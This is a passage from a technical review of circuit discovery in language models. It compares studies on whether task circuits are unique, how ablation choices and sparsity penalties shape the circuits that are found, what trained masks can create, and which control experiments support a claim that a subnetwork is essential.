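The search used DiscoGP's trained edge gates and replaced removed edges with zeros. After finding one circuit, it penalized opening any gate the first had used. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, or 4.1% of the 2,351 distinct edges between them. Both had 100% accuracy, and their complements scored about 46%, slightly below guessing. On eight other tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%, and all had at least 91% accuracy.

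Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46 edges, so the overlap was roughly twice what chance would give. The extra cost also matters, as repeated searches show:

| Search | Overlap of example pair | Edges in all 20 circuits | Edges in any circuit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different random starts | 18.5% | 20 | 6,560 | 99.95% |
| Cost for reusing edges | 4.1% | 11 | 7,382 | 99.6% |

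The paper concludes that language models don't have one privileged mechanism per task, but the 20 circuits have more in common than a count of their shared edges suggests. The 11 edges common to all of them reached over 90% accuracy on their own. Three of those edges, which form a path from the input through the first feed-forward layer and one late attention head to the output, reached 86.7%.

Removing any one of these three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so no single edge is necessary. Removing any two lowered accuracy to about 31%, so the model tended to choose the wrong name. This is surprising for a chain, since cutting one link should stop the signal along it. Searches that excluded all three edges found no circuit above 80% accuracy.

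The paper argues that even this core is replaceable, because searches that treated the two name orders as separate tasks found good circuits without it. But separating the orders makes the task much easier, since the answer is always the first name in one order and always the second in the other. A circuit that copies the name from a fixed position could solve either half alone but not both, so this result doesn't show that the core is replaceable for the original task.

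The number of circuits that qualify also depends on how much of the model's output a circuit must reproduce. When Edge Pruning optimised only for the choice between the names, its least similar circuits overlapped by 6.4%. When it had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the lowest overlap was 34%. The paper attributes this apparent stability to edges that preserve the overall output rather than the task. Higher overlap would also be expected if fewer circuits can pass a more demanding test.

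The paper supports its experiments with a counting argument. If each edge adds its own contribution to the output, and there are more circuits than distinguishable outputs, two circuits must produce nearly the same output. In the proof's simplified graph, GPT-2 small has 156 edges, which allow at most about 10⁴⁶ circuits of any one size. With 100 distinguishable values per output, this guarantees a match on at most 22 outputs, far fewer than in a test with hundreds of sentences. The argument also shows only that the two circuits agree with each other. Their agreement with the full model is an assumption, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

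### Different circuits, possibly one mechanism

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, asked whether circuits that look different also compute different things. Their main task was copying, in which the model receives five words, a target word, ten distracting words and the same five words again, and must then produce the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed condition. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia language models.

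In the largest model, circuits from different bands overlapped by 36.6% on average and circuits from the same band by only 38.5%, so most of the variation came from repeating the search with new examples. Every circuit beat 100 random circuits of the same size, and removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 0.4% or lower.

The researchers then took the edges found in all five conditions and added edges found in only one. In the largest model, these band-specific edges raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and 73 points on the others, while the same number of random edges raised it by one point. The band-specific edges were therefore useful well beyond their own band. Edges found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model except the smallest.

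A finding of no specialisation is informative only if the method can detect specialisation where it exists, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt, and after another, it had to use a memorised table. In six models, direct ablation confirmed that the rules depended on different components. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79%, compared with 21% for different rules, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they differ this much.

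The two papers, which share an author, Jingcheng Niu, reach more similar conclusions than their titles suggest. Both papers found that the circuits share a core that accounts for most of their performance on the task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* treats structurally different circuits as different mechanisms, while Bayat Makou and colleagues ask whether the circuits do the same computation.

The evidence for a single mechanism is stronger for the copying task, whose rule stays the same across bands. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the researchers replaced the internal state at the last position with one from another band, and the output followed the new state at least 94% of the time. They did this in the full models, so the result does not show that two extracted circuits work the same way. A direct test would swap internal states between the low-overlap circuits for names.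 Bayat Makou and colleagues also acknowledge that their results cannot establish whether a model contains several independent pathways. Establishing this would require ablating several circuits in the same model.

### Why searches disagree

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) separates three kinds of variation: between samples of similar sentences, between phrasings of the task, and between the faithfulness scores of individual sentences.

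A better way of scoring edges, called CEAP, reduced the variation between samples. The standard method, EAP-IG, changes the input in steps from a contrasting sentence to the real one. It multiplies an edge's total change by the average gradient over all the steps. Suppose the gradient is 4 in the first half and 0 in the second, and the edge changes by 1 only in the second half. EAP-IG gives the edge a score of 2, although the edge's change has no effect. CEAP multiplies the change in each step by that step's gradient and gives a score of 0. Circuits found with CEAP were at least about as stable as those found with EAP-IG.

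Circuits still varied with the phrasing of the task. When GPT-2 small had to match verbs to their subjects, the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase the task in countless ways.

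They also tested the weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues. Greater sparsity increased the overlap between circuits for different templates, but it increased the overlap between those for different tasks by a similar amount. The models may therefore have packed more functions into the same weights without using one general algorithm.

Low overlap alone does not prove that templates use different computations, by the standard of Bayat Makou and colleagues. Wu and colleagues, however, give one example of a functional difference, in which a circuit chosen to encourage plural verbs in one sentence encouraged singular verbs in another. Running each template's circuit on all the other templates would show how common such differences are.

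The variation between individual scores is mostly harmless. Wu and colleagues define unfaithfulness as

|1 − circuit's effect / full model's effect|

If the full model's effect is 0.8 and the circuit's is 0.6, the score is 0.25. If the effects are 0.01 and 0.21, the gap is still 0.2 but the score is 20. So a very bad score can simply mean that the full model barely responded to the sentence.

Some searches do find only one sufficient subnetwork. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) examined six language models with 144 attention heads each. In five of them, only one of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads was sufficient. This result concerns only the smallest sufficient set, and whole heads offer far fewer alternatives than single edges. The result also depends on the threshold for sufficiency. Late in one model's training, the best pair crossed that threshold twice while the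 model's accuracy stayed above 97%.

Whether a subnetwork is essential may also depend on how confident the model is in its answer. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected neuron groups in language models and found that alternatives were common when the model was unsure and less common when it was confident.

### Masks that create a function

Training a mask can identify which connections a trained network uses for a task, but it can also create an ability that the network did not have. For example, a strong lottery ticket is a subnetwork of a randomly initialised network that, unlike an ordinary lottery ticket, performs well without any training of its weights.

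Choosing connections can replace training because random weights can add up to useful ones. Suppose four paths carry the same signal with weights of 0.9, −0.4, 0.3 and −0.7, and the task needs a weight of 0.5. Keeping only the first two paths gives exactly 0.5. Ten random weights have 1,024 possible sums, and each additional weight doubles that number, so a few spare paths allow a close match. Pensia and colleagues proved that a random ReLU network can be pruned to approximate any ReLU network of a given size. The random network needs to be twice as deep as the target and wider by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the product of the target's width and depth.

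Edge-popup, the best-known search method, found a subnetwork of a random Wide ResNet-50 that matched a trained ResNet-34 on ImageNet photographs.

Tsayag and Lindenbaum searched with Gaussian gates instead:

| Network | Task | Sparsity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | Handwritten digits | 45% | 96% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 88% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 91.5% | 83.1% |
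| ViT-base | CIFAR-10 | 90% | 76% |
| Swin-T | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 80% |

The masked random network has an error of 4%, compared with about 1.6% for an ordinarily trained LeNet-300-100 and 90% for guessing. The random network did not contain a digit classifier in any useful sense before the search, since the information about digits came from the images used to train the mask.

A mask can carry more information than the training labels. Specifying which 45% of 266,200 weights to remove takes about 264,000 bits, while the labels of all 60,000 training images take about 199,000. The 264,000 bits are an upper limit on what the mask could store, and the good accuracy on new images shows that it did more than memorise labels.

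The same calculation makes very small circuits more convincing. Choosing 1,158 of GPT-2 small's edges takes about 7,200 bits, but choosing three takes 42. A three-edge mask can therefore encode little of the function itself, so most of the circuit's ability must come from the trained weights.

### Control experiments

The most direct control is to train a mask of the same size, with the same data and settings, on a network with random weights, as Wei and colleagues did for their speech models. The trained weights explain the difference in accuracy between this network and the trained one. It is stricter to keep the trained word embeddings and randomise only the later layers, as Cao and colleagues did with BERT, because embeddings alone can solve part of a language task.

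Searches that don't train a mask need this control too. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for readable features in three language models and repeated the search on untrained versions. It found none of 175 features in two of the untrained models and 11 in the third. Average scores in the untrained models were still 0.60 to 0.68, where 0.5 is chance, so comparing the trained models only with chance would have exaggerated the effect of training.

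Held-out examples show whether a mask has merely fitted its training set. New sentences with the same template are a weak test, because the results of Wu and colleagues suggest that another template may need a different circuit. Held-out tasks test whether the circuit is specific to the original task. If removing a circuit for choosing names also ruins the model's grammar, the circuit is necessary for language in general, and removing it reveals little about how the model chooses names.

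DiscoGP trains the complement to fail, so its failure on the training examples is partly a result of that training and is weaker evidence that the subnetwork is essential. The complement could still contain a working mechanism whose output other parts cancel. Better tests are to check the complement on new examples and to search it for another circuit.

Even a circuit that performs well on the target task may work differently from the full model. A 2026 post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicated the main results of Gao and colleagues and presented evidence that their pruned circuits do not reflect the model's computations. Comparing the internal activity of the circuit and the full model, as well as their final answers, can reveal this problem.

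### Effects of the ablation and the penalty

The value that replaces a removed part can change the size of a circuit, its stability and whether it works at all. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* ran ACDC on the name task with the same threshold, changing only the order in which it tested attention heads:

| Replacement for removed edges | Average edges | Edges in every circuit | Edges in any circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
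| Value from a contrasting input | 353 | 174 | 608 |
| Zero | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 |

The circuits shared 29% of all the edges found when using contrasting inputs, but only 4% when using zeros. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) kept 67 heads identified as important and replaced the others at the final position. Replacing them with average values from ordinary text lowered the model's preference for the right answer from 1.13 nats to about −0.8. By that test, the 67 heads were not sufficient, even though the researchers had traced the computation to them.

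A circuit can also appear sufficient because the test keeps edges that the search rejected. Many studies select edges but then keep all outgoing edges of every selected component. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points for the edges common to all five conditions.

The sparsity penalty affects necessity and uniqueness directly. In the example with two independent copies, suppose training minimises the average loss per example plus a penalty for each open connection:

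| Penalty per connection | Cost with both copies | Cost with one copy | Cost with neither | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.69 | Both copies |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.69 | One copy |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 1.05 | 0.69 | No circuit |

Whether the subnetwork found is essential depends on the strength of the sparsity penalty, even when the network is the same. With a weak penalty, the subnetwork is both sufficient and necessary for the task. With a moderate penalty, it is sufficient but not necessary, because the network contains redundant copies of the same computation and chance decides which one is kept. With a strong penalty, the task appears to need no connections.

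### Supporting a claim that a subnetwork is essential

1. Before searching, define the task, the kind of part to remove, the replacement value and the accuracy that counts as success. Set aside new examples and new phrasings.
2. Train masks from several random starts and at several penalties. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend at least three extractions, keeping the edges that appear in most of them.
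3. Test sufficiency on the held-out examples, keeping only the selected connections. Compare the result with random masks of the same size and with masks trained on a random network.
4. Test necessity by removing the subnetwork from the full model, using at least two replacement values. Measure the damage to other tasks as well.
5. Search again with a cost for reusing connections. If another circuit works, test the connections the two have in common, and test each circuit on the other's examples.
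6. Limit the claim to what passed. If the candidates are few enough to test every subset, the search can establish uniqueness among them. Otherwise, it can show only that no alternative turned up.
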